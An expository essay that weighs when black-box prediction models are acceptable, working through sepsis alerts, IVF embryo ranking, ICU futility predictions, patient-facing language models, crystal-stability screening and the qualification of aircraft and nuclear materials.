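Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, apparently because an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one. Their study is a preprint, and they used Epic's model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues, with tuned models and a 12-hour window, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions. A hospital that skips the tuning should expect results closer to Tuttle's.

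Both studies counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can therefore look correct because it prompted a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small here, but it is larger in some other decisions.

The interpretable alternative is the qSOFA score, which has three items: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. In a trial that NEJM Clinician describes, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia introduced an alert at different times, in random order. The alert went off whenever a patient had two of the three signs. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports the results for 60,055 patients. With the alert, staff ordered intravenous fluids about twice as often within 12 hours, and patients were 15% less likely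 to die in hospital within 90 days.

According to Wong and colleagues, version 2 predicts sepsis better than qSOFA, but they didn't measure whether using it saves lives. The Saudi trial did measure this for a qSOFA alert. It compared the alert with no alert, so it doesn't show that qSOFA beats Epic's model. But a hospital can give its patients a tested benefit without a black box, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use one.

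Evidence for other machine learning alerts is weaker than it first looks. In a study of more than 590,000 patient visits using the TREWS model, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill or on better-staffed shifts, so the comparison isn't fair. Deaths fell by a similar proportion in a before-and-after study of a deep learning model. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine learning alert in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is encouraging, but faster antibiotics don't necessarily lead to fewer deaths.

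A hospital that still uses version 1 should replace it. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. A hospital with no alert would do better to start with the three-item score. Meanwhile, it can run version 2 silently, tune it and set a local threshold, then introduce it ward by ward in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with qSOFA.

### Choosing embryos for IVF

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days. Usually two to four develop far enough to transfer to the womb. An embryologist chooses one to transfer and freezes the other viable ones. Neural networks can now rank embryos from time-lapse images.

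The harm from a bad ranking depends mostly on what happens to the low-ranked embryos. Suppose a couple has three embryos, only one of which would lead to a birth. If the clinic tries them in random order, it needs two transfers on average. A perfect model would find the right one first and save one transfer on average. If the clinic freezes the others and they survive thawing, a bad ranking means delay, expense and grief, but the couple can still have the child. If the clinic throws away the low-ranked embryos and the right one is among them, the mistake is permanent and nobody will find out.

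Impressive accuracy figures tell a couple very little here. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, discuss a model called IVY, which predicted whether an embryo would lead to a foetal heartbeat with an AUC of 0.93. Critics pointed out that most of the embryos in the data were so poor that any embryologist would have discarded them. An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 embryos, 800 are obviously poor and never implant. Of the 200 good ones, 60 implant and 140 don't. A model that recognises the poor embryos but only guesses among the good ones has an AUC of

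(800 × 1 + 140 × 0.5)/940 = 0.93.

This model would be useless to the clinic, which only needs help choosing among the good embryos. In another study, a network was about 97% accurate at telling good embryos from poor ones, but the researchers had left out embryos of fair quality. They had also used embryologists' opinions as the right answers, so the network could learn to agree with embryologists but not to improve on them.

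Live births are a better measure, but they take a long time to observe and also depend on the mother's health. An embryo that nobody transfers has no outcome. Developers can count it as a failure, which trains the model to repeat embryologists' past choices, or leave it out, which limits the training data to embryos that embryologists selected.

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it compares births among women, so researchers don't need to know what the unused embryos would have done. In 2021, Afnan and colleagues found one registered trial and no published results, and argued that clinics shouldn't use the models until such results were available. By 2024 the models were on the market, but in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, Koplin, Johnston and colleagues still thought further research might be necessary to establish that they were accurate and useful.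 The trials need to be large. About 26% of treatment cycles in the UK lead to a live birth, and a trial needs about 2,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

Afnan and colleagues also object to opacity itself. Male and female embryos develop slightly differently in the first days, so a model might unintentionally favour one sex, even when parents want to leave that to chance. An embryologist might notice which feature was responsible in a readable model, but with a black box the clinic would have to count the boys and girls born. If 55% of the embryos the model selected were male, the clinic would need about 780 births to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

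They also fear "machine paternalism", in which embryologists who can't see the model's reasons obey it anyway. Koplin and colleagues add that if a model is better than the embryologist, she arguably ought to defer to it, and it then seems perverse to hold her responsible for the result. But they doubt that opacity is a decisive objection, because embryologists also disagree with one another, favour features that may not matter and can't fully explain their choices. Afnan and colleagues concede that parents can make a decision that reflects their values without knowing about cell symmetry, as long as they know the risks, the benefits and how certain these are.

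That concession weakens the argument about informed parents but not the one about sex, because the parents' values matter there whether or not they understand embryology. Koplin and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly favour a disease trait that happens to go with a higher chance of implantation.

An interpretable alternative is feasible. Afnan and colleagues describe a system in which separate networks each measure something about the embryo that an embryologist can check. A points score or a small decision tree would then combine those measurements. Having an embryologist check the measurements is the closest the clinic can get to an independent check before the transfer, although it doesn't test the prediction itself.

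Until a large trial shows that using a black-box model leads to more live births, a clinic should use one only to suggest an order among embryos that an embryologist has already judged viable. It should freeze the remaining viable embryos, tell the parents that it uses a model, and let them decline its use.

### Predicting that treatment is futile

Doctors call treatment futile when it has almost no chance of helping, or when the patient wouldn't want the life it could preserve. In intensive care, this judgement usually leads doctors to stop life support. If the judgement is wrong, a patient who would have recovered dies. When doctors wrongly continue treatment, the patient may suffer for longer and occupy a bed that someone else needs.

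Under the threshold formula given earlier, someone who thinks wrongly ending a life is 99 times as bad as prolonging hopeless treatment should stop treatment only if the chance of death even with treatment is at least 99%. Many people would set the threshold higher. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that any fixed cut-off is arbitrary, and that a patient can reasonably want a treatment with a tiny chance of success when the alternative is certain death.

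A hospital would want to know how often the model is right, but acting on the prediction destroys the evidence. Suppose 1,000 patients are in intensive care, and with full treatment 260 of them would die. A model flags 100 patients as hopeless, and doctors stop treating all 100. The table compares a fairly good model with one that picks patients at random:

| | Fairly good model | Random picks |
|---|---|---|
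| Flagged patients who would have died anyway | 80 | 26 |
| Flagged patients who would have survived with treatment | 20 | 74 |
| Flagged patients who die after treatment stops | 100 | 100 |
| Precision according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Precision if treatment had continued | 80% | 26% |

Both models have a perfect record. Their specificity also looks perfect, because no flagged patient survived. The fairly good model has caused 20 deaths, all of which count as correct predictions. The only sign of them is the rise in total deaths from 260 to 280, which is within normal year-to-year variation.

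Testing the model at another hospital won't expose the error if that hospital also stops treatment for patients like these. A larger test only makes the false figure more precise. A calibration check will miss the error too, because once treatment stops, patients with a predicted 99% risk of death will die at least that often. This error is harder to spot than the one in the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective, because a doctor could see that the asthma pattern made no medical sense, whereas predicting death for very sick patients looks reasonable. A readable score trained on the same records has the same fault.

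Prince and colleagues warn that AI may make the problem worse by treating predicted outcomes as data. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain brain injury would survive with full treatment, but doctors have been stopping treatment early for 30% of all patients with the injury, regardless of how ill each one was. Those patients die, so the records show 7% survival, and a model trained on the records predicts 7%. A hospital that stops treatment when predicted survival is below 8% would then stop it for everyone with the injury, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, would predict 0% survival.

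Doctors also make self-fulfilling predictions when they decide without a model. But they stop treatment at different points, so some patients survive whom other doctors would have wrongly given up on. If every hospital uses the same model with the same cut-off, there will be no such survivors to reveal the model's errors.

The only good evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued whatever the model predicted. A hospital can collect it by running the model without showing clinicians the predictions, and recording the reason each time treatment is stopped. To show that fewer than 1% of flagged patients would survive with full treatment, the hospital needs about 300 flagged patients who received full treatment and all died. Patients whose treatment was stopped early can't count towards the 300. If 40 of 100 flagged patients had their treatment stopped and the other 60 died despite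 full treatment, the share of the 100 who could have survived might be anywhere from none to 40%.

Researchers may also be able to learn from differences in the rules about who may stop treatment. In Texas, a doctor may withdraw treatment she judges futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, doctors must try to resolve the conflict with the patient's representatives, and the final decision rests with the representatives or an independent board. Similar patients may therefore be treated for longer in one place than in the other. Researchers could compare their survival, although the patients and hospitals will also differ in other ways.

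Even an accurate prediction wouldn't settle whether the patient would find the predicted life worth living. Families and other representatives misjudge what the patient wants in a third to a half of cases. Prince and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that would predict a person's preferences from her own writings and records. They also suggest that software could show a family and the doctors which facts they disagree about. They conclude that, under certain conditions, AI could ethically help resolve disputes about whether treatment is futile. These uses are much safer than predicting death, because a family can challenge the results while the patient is still alive.

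A hospital should therefore not stop treatment because a model predicts death. It could use a high predicted risk as a prompt to talk to the patient or her family early, as long as treatment continues during the conversation. The conversation could still influence them, so the doctor shouldn't present the model's estimate as a proven chance of survival.

### Language models that advise patients

Patients can ask a language model for advice without involving a doctor or hospital. The worst error is false reassurance, such as telling someone having a heart attack that she has indigestion. The alternative might be a phone call to a nurse, a web search or waiting until Monday, so even a fairly inaccurate model could be an improvement for some people.

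A model's test score is poor evidence of how well its users will do. Sánchez's 2026 review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If physicians gained so little from an accurate model, patients can't count on doing better. Patients have to know which symptoms to mention, and they are less able to recognise a bad answer. No one else checks the answer before they act on it. A developer would have to test the model on real patients and follow up the ones it told to stay at home.

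Renewing a prescription is a narrower task, and it does better on most of the steps. The main danger is renewing a drug that has become unsafe, perhaps because the patient's kidneys have got worse or another doctor has prescribed something that interacts with it. Ordinary software can check the dose, the interactions and the date of the last blood test against written rules. Those rules provide an independent check on the language model. They may also be an interpretable alternative that makes the model unnecessary for anything except the conversation. If one severe error outweighs the benefit of 1,000 routine renewals, the 3L/b rule requires 3,000 renewals with follow-up and no severe error. A large pharmacy could collect those fairly quickly while a pharmacist approved each one.

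### The four verdicts

| Decision | Verdict | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Use the tested version, with at least one radiologist on every mammogram | Later screening rounds show that most of the extra cancers were harmless, or a new version leads to more interval cancers |
| Sepsis alerts | Replace Epic's version 1, start with the three-item score, and run version 2 silently before a trial | A randomised trial in which version 2 saves more lives than the three-item score |
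| Choosing embryos | Only suggest an order among viable embryos, and freeze the rest | A large randomised trial that shows more live births and no unwanted selection of traits |
| Predicting futility | Don't stop treatment because of the prediction | Several hundred flagged patients who received full treatment regardless, with almost no survivors |

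## The steps applied to materials science

Materials scientists use similar networks for decisions with very different stakes. A laboratory loses some weeks of work if it tries to make the wrong crystal, but using the wrong alloy in a turbine disc can kill everyone on the aircraft.

### What makes a crystal stable

*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) estimates that chemists have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements, while more than ten billion four-element compounds look chemically plausible. No laboratory can test them all, so a model picks candidates, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory (DFT) checks them, and chemists try to make some of those that pass.

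Scientists first need to find out whether a candidate is stable, meaning that its atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. They plot the energy of every known compound against its composition and draw a line under the lowest points, like a string pulled tight from below. Compounds on this line, called the *convex hull*, are stable. Any other compound's height above the line is the energy per atom it would release by breaking down into stable ones.

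Most models don't predict this height directly. They predict the formation energy, which is the compound's energy relative to that of its pure elements, and software then works out the hull. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is risky. Across 85,014 compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, formation energies typically differed from their average by 0.95 electronvolts (eV) per atom, but the energies that decide stability differed from theirs by only 0.12 eV per atom. A model can therefore predict formation energies well and still be poor at telling which compounds are stable.

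### How small errors produce many false positives

Suppose a compound has an energy of −1.42 eV per atom and the best competing mixture has −1.40. The compound is stable by 0.02 eV, or 20 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. DFT tends to make similar errors for similar compounds, so if it puts both energies 100 meV too high, the difference is still 20 meV. A network's errors cancel much less. If it predicts the mixture's energy correctly but puts the compound's 30 meV too high, an error of about 2%, the stable compound appears unstable. An equal error in the other direction can make an unstable compound appear stable.

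More unstable compounds than stable ones lie near the hull, so random errors cause more false positives than false negatives. In one large set of hypothetical crystals, Kang and colleagues found 1.6 times as many in the 25 meV above the hull as in the 25 meV below it.

Bartel and colleagues tested six models that used only a compound's chemical formula. Between 25% and 38% of the compounds these models predicted to be stable were not. (Bartel and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it is 1 minus the precision.) About 40% of the compounds in the database were stable, a far higher share than would be stable among the candidates in a search for new materials.

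In a more realistic test, the training data excluded 267 compounds of lithium, manganese, oxygen and one other metal, of which only nine were stable. No formula-only model found more than three of the nine, and the one that found three also raised 24 false alarms. A network that also used the crystal structure found five, with six false alarms. But it had the unfair advantage of receiving the final structure from DFT, which nobody has for an undiscovered compound.

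Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, removes this advantage by giving each model only a rough starting structure. Its test set contains 215,488 hypothetical crystals, of which about 15% are stable. In the 2024 results, which newer models have overtaken, the best of 13 models found 86% of the stable crystals and rejected 95% of the unstable ones, so 77% of its picks were stable. With the same error rates, if only 1% of the candidates had been stable, 16% of its picks would have been stable.

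A smaller average error doesn't guarantee better picks. In the same results, a network called CGCNN had an average error of 138 meV per atom and a precision of 44%. A modified version had a smaller error, 113 meV, but a precision of only 39%. Riebesell and colleagues explain that the modified version placed more crystals close to the hull, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is classed as stable. A laboratory should therefore compare models by the share of their picks that are right, measured on a test set with a realistic proportion of stable crystals.

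The reference values for these tests come from DFT, which has errors of its own. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) compares three DFT databases on the same metallic crystals. (MLIPs are machine-learned interatomic potentials, such as CHGNet.) For half of the crystals, two databases differed by less than 6–8 meV per atom, but much larger differences for a minority raised the average to 16–30 meV. The best network agreed with one database about as closely as a second database did. If DFT puts a candidate 5 meV below the hull, the laboratory should therefore treat its stability as uncertain.

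### A remedy for rare materials

In the band-gap data described at the start, 94% of compounds had a gap of zero. This raises a similar problem, because the materials people want are rare. Kailkhura and colleagues tried to solve it by replacing one large model with several smaller ones. They divided compounds into three classes by band gap and trained a classifier on a more even mixture of the classes. They then trained a separate model to predict the gap within each class. Finally, they predicted five properties of each compound and used those predictions as extra inputs for a second round, a form of transfer learning.

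For the 1% of compounds with the widest gaps, the results were:

| | Average error (eV) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| Separate models | 0.81 | −0.43 |
| Separate models with transfer learning | 0.70 | −0.24 |

Kailkhura and colleagues conclude that users can have high accuracy without sacrificing explainability. The table only partly supports this. The average error fell, but R² was lower than for the single model, which means the largest errors grew. The method did better on most of the other properties. Kailkhura and colleagues concede that new data may be the only solution for the rarest compounds.

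The smaller models aren't interpretable in the sense used here either. Each is a sum of many decision trees, and the second round depends on the output of the first. Users get two post hoc explanations, a list of the variables that mattered most and some similar known compounds. Oviedo and colleagues warn that common importance scores tend to favour variables with wide ranges, and that correlations with other variables can hide a variable's real importance.

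A more useful part of the work is a trust score that ignores the model's own confidence. It compares a new compound's average distance from known compounds in the predicted class (d₁) with its distance from nearby compounds in the other classes (d₂):

trust score = 1 − d₁/(d₁ + d₂).

A score of 0.5 means the compound is as close to the other classes as to the predicted one. The three compounds that the classifier had wrongly called conductors, each with a confidence of at least 0.998, had trust scores of 0.27 to 0.43. Rhodium, which it had classified correctly, had a score of 0.80. These results are encouraging, but four examples are too few to tell how often the score works.

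The trust score was also fairly unhelpful when Kailkhura and colleagues searched 4,500 undiscovered compounds for solar cell materials. The six candidates they list scored between 0.49 and 0.59, which gives little reason to prefer the predicted class. A chemist might immediately reject two of them because they contain the radioactive elements promethium and thorium.

### When to attempt, check or discard

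A laboratory with a calibrated probability can make the choice more systematically. CrystalJev, the method in Kang and colleagues' October 2026 preprint, runs a candidate once through an existing interatomic potential and converts the result into a probability p that the crystal is stable. Let a stable crystal be worth 1 and an attempt cost c. An attempt is then worth p − c on average, so the laboratory should make it when

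p ≥ c.

The laboratory could also pay k for a check, such as a DFT calculation, and make the attempt only if the crystal passes. If the check is always right, this option is worth p(1 − c) − k. It beats discarding the candidate when p > k/(1 − c), and it beats an immediate attempt when p < 1 − k/c. The check is therefore worth its cost only when

k/(1 − c) < p < 1 − k/c.

These limits play the same role as Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for testing a patient. If c is 0.5 and k is 0.05, the laboratory should check only candidates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9:

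| Probability of stability | Value of attempting now | Value of checking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.025 | Discard |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | Check |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.425 | Attempt |

A less reliable check is worth using over a narrower range. If k is more than c(1 − c), which is 0.25 here, no candidate is worth checking.

Most screening studies instead use a fixed rule and call a crystal stable if its predicted energy is on or below the hull. Kang and colleagues calculated how much an attempt would have to cost for this rule to be the best choice. Across 25 potentials trained on Materials Project data, this cost ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 of a stable crystal's value. A laboratory that switches potentials may therefore change its assumption about costs without noticing. If an attempt actually costs 0.7 of a stable crystal's value,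 using calibrated probabilities instead of the fixed rule gains the equivalent of about 13 stable crystals per 1,000 candidates.

Costs are easier to estimate than in medicine, since a laboratory knows roughly what a calculation or a month of a chemist's time costs. The value of finding a stable crystal is harder to judge, because the crystal may turn out to be useless.

### A registered test on new crystals

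Kang and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities hold for new candidates. They generated 8,000 crystals by swapping similar elements in known structures, and registered their forecasts for random samples before running the DFT calculations. Of the 1,984 crystals with results, 113 (5.7%) were stable. Forecasts based on eight different potentials were all too high, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, which is equivalent to forecasting about 131 to 157 stable crystals instead of 113.

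The potentials still ranked the crystals well, with AUCs from 0.93 to 0.97, so a laboratory that only wanted to try the best candidates first would hardly have noticed the problem. But a laboratory deciding how many attempts to fund would have expected too many successes.

The forecasts might have been too high because the new crystals differed from the old ones, or because Kang and colleagues had run DFT slightly differently. They recalculated 1,099 of the old crystals with their own settings and found nearly the same share to be stable as before, so they conclude that the new crystals differed. However, when they repeated the calculations for crystals near the hull from different starting positions, the stable share rose by 0.7 percentage points. This could explain part of the excess, and the remaining excess was statistically significant for only three of the eight forecasts.

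The most reliable remedy was to run the calculations for a few hundred of the new crystals and recalibrate on the results. After recalibration on 595 results, the forecasts for the next 1,389 crystals were off by between −0.9 and 0.8 points, and none of the errors was statistically significant. Two methods that needed no new results worked less well. One removed only part of the bias, and the other overcorrected. Simple recalibration on only 25 results made the forecasts worse in more than half of the random draws.

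In the preprint, DFT found that 98 of the 100 crystals the main potential ranked highest were stable against the Materials Project's hull. When Kang and colleagues added competing compounds from a larger database, Alexandria, only 52 were still stable. The potential had predicted stability against the original hull almost perfectly, but that hull was missing many competing compounds. More DFT calculations on the same 100 crystals would not have revealed this.

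The registered test is strong evidence about DFT results, though it comes from a preprint by the method's developers. The test doesn't measure how many of the crystals a chemist could make, and Kang and colleagues expect the shift from calculations to experiments to be the largest.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

Making a compound is a more independent check on a prediction than another calculation, but someone still has to identify the product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made powders based on computer predictions. It used machine learning both to plan its experiments and to interpret the results. The paper's original title had "novel" in place of "inorganic", and its original abstract, which the research index QxMD reproduces, claimed 41 novel compounds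 from 58 targets in 17 days.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on where its atoms are. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, questioned whether the automated refinement was reliable and objected that the analysis neglected compositional disorder. A prediction may put two metals in separate, regular positions when in the real powder they are mixed at random over the same positions. The powder may then be a known disordered compound. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), powder diffraction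 can settle this only if someone fits both an ordered and a disordered structure to the data.

The prediction can also miss disorder. Riebesell and colleagues point out that large DFT searches often use small repeating units, which can impose an order that the real material doesn't have. If the check also leaves out disorder, it can't reveal this error, however precisely the robot measures the pattern.

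Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran the A-Lab, replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he offered further data, which he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the laboratory's automation, but the better refinement is necessary to support a claim to have made a new compound.

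A correction in 2026 settled much of the dispute. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the correction upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive, so the amended paper lists 36 compounds from 57 targets. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty from materials new to science to materials new to the prediction platform.

Novelty needs a separate check because a compound missing from a database may still have been reported in an old journal. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* describes another project, in which Prein and colleagues reported making 7 of 16 predicted compounds but said chemists had already reported six of the seven.

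A laboratory can guard against both problems with modest extra effort by fitting disordered structures as well as ordered ones, confirming the result with a second kind of measurement, and searching the literature before announcing a discovery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* similarly recommends independent measurements and separate counts of attempts, reported candidates and confirmed compounds. With these checks, a laboratory can use any black box to choose what to make. Even without them, the A-Lab's errors hurt nobody, though they led to a correction and some wasted effort.

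### Approving a material for a critical part

Suppose a network predicts that a new alloy would make a lighter turbine disc. Choosing the alloy for study belongs to the context of discovery, and approving it for flight belongs to the context of justification. The alternative is an alloy that has been in service for decades. A false negative means airlines keep flying a heavier disc and burn more fuel, while a false positive means the new disc may burst in flight.

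If the harm from one burst disc outweighs the fuel saved on ten million flights, the manufacturer needs 3L/b, or 30 million, flights without a failure that the old alloy would have avoided. It can't have that evidence before the new alloy first flies.

Laboratory data don't fill the gap, partly because the worst failures take a long time. A fatigue crack grows a little with each cycle of loading, perhaps for years, before the part breaks. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons slowly make the steel pressure vessel more brittle. A new alloy has no long service record. An old alloy's record may contain few failures because engineers retired parts early, so a network trained on it would learn mostly from parts that survived.

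Test pieces are also smaller than real parts. Fatigue cracks often start at a rare defect, such as a pore or a speck of ceramic, and a large part is more likely to contain one. If a small specimen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous defect, a laboratory that tests 300 specimens has a 74% chance of seeing none. A disc with the volume of 200 specimens still has about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

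A designer also needs to know how weak the weakest pieces are, which a network that predicts only average strength doesn't show. Suppose it correctly predicts an average of 500 megapascals (MPa). If strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 MPa, 99% of pieces are stronger than about 453 MPa. If the standard deviation is 40 MPa, that figure drops to about 407 MPa. The scatter depends heavily on how the factory casts, forges and heats the metal, so a model given only the alloy's composition can't predict it.

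Engineers still need tests when a model is interpretable. A formula that links strength to grain size is easier to compare with known physics, but in Muckley's extrapolation study, both a simple formula and the black boxes predicted poorly on unfamiliar materials. Oviedo and colleagues warn that when two variables are closely correlated, such as the amounts of two ingredients, some methods for simplifying a model arbitrarily keep only one. An engineer who believes the resulting formula might control the wrong ingredient.

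### What physical tests and margins still do

Aviation rules account for scatter by requiring tests of the material itself. For a part whose failure would destroy a component, US rules for large aircraft generally require a design strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. That strength must be based on enough tests of material that meets an approved specification. A network's predictions can't replace those tests, however accurate they have been for other alloys.

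The number of specimens needed follows from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If an engineer tests 299 specimens and uses the lowest strength measured, there is a 95% chance that at least 99% of the material is stronger, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Where other parts can take over the load, the rules allow a strength that 90% of the material exceeds, so 29 specimens are enough. An engineer who can justify a particular shape for the distribution of strengths may need fewer.

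These tests are feasible because they measure a property of the material, so engineers don't have to wait for accidents. An engineer can pull each specimen until it breaks and record its strength, but a service record with no failures shows only that the parts were strong enough for the loads they carried.

Safety margins cover some of what the tests miss. The structure of a large aircraft generally has to withstand 1.5 times the highest load that engineers expect in service. This margin allows for a somewhat weaker piece of metal or a harder landing than planned, but protects much less against fatigue. In many smooth metal specimens, fatigue life is roughly inversely proportional to the tenth power of stress, so a part that behaves this way lasts only about 39% as long if the real stress is 10% higher than the designer assumed. No fixed margin is sure to protect against a mechanism that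 everyone overlooked, such as a new alloy's sensitivity to salt. Engineers therefore also test whole structures over many cycles and inspect parts in service for cracks.

Nuclear plants can check for embrittlement before it becomes dangerous. Operators of many reactors keep samples of the vessel's steel in capsules inside the vessel, usually closer to the core than the wall is. The samples reach a given neutron dose before the wall does, so engineers can remove and break them to see how brittle the wall will become. This is an independent check in the full sense, since it doesn't depend on any model and usually comes before the harm. A black box could reasonably help decide which samples to study, but an operator shouldn't use its prediction to cancel the next capsule test.

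Batteries are harder to test for rare failures because a fire may start from a tiny manufacturing defect in one cell. Suppose one cell in ten million catches fire. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need to test 30 million cells without a fire to show that the rate is no higher than that. Even at that rate, it should expect about 50 fires if it sells 100,000 cars with 5,000 cells each.

The standard safety tests for transporting lithium batteries include heating, short circuits, and impact or crushing. These tests show how a battery responds to abuse, but not how often defects will occur. A manufacturer can also deliberately start a fire in one cell and check that it doesn't spread. If the pack reliably contains the fire, each failure does much less harm, so L falls and the manufacturer needs less certainty about the failure rate. Containing fires improves safety more than slightly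 better predictions of which cells will fail.

### Where a black box is acceptable

In each of these uses, the answer depends on what would catch the model's error before it did harm:

| Use | What would catch an error | Is a black box acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing crystals to calculate or make | DFT, then measurements of the product | Yes |
| Announcing a new compound | Nothing, unless someone measures the product independently and searches the literature | Not as the main evidence |
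| Choosing alloys for qualification tests | The tests | Yes |
| Suggesting extra inspections | The normal inspections, which continue | Yes |
| Replacing strength tests, delaying inspections or reducing a safety margin | Often nothing until the part fails | No |

The same network can appear in several rows. An engineer might use the network to find suspicious spots in ultrasound scans of a disc. If she examines those spots and still inspects the rest of the disc as carefully as before, passengers are no worse off when the network misses a crack. If the airline stops inspecting the discs that the network clears, a disc with a missed crack can stay in service until it bursts.

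A manufacturer that wants to rely more on a model can start building evidence now by registering the model's predictions of the lowest and average strength before each qualification test, as Kang and colleagues did with their forecasts. This costs almost nothing, because the manufacturer has to run the tests anyway. After several hundred predictions for one family of alloys and one manufacturing process, it could ask the regulator to accept fewer specimens for the next similar alloy. The record wouldn't cover a new process or a failure that takes twenty years to develop, so the manufacturer would still need long-term tests and inspections.
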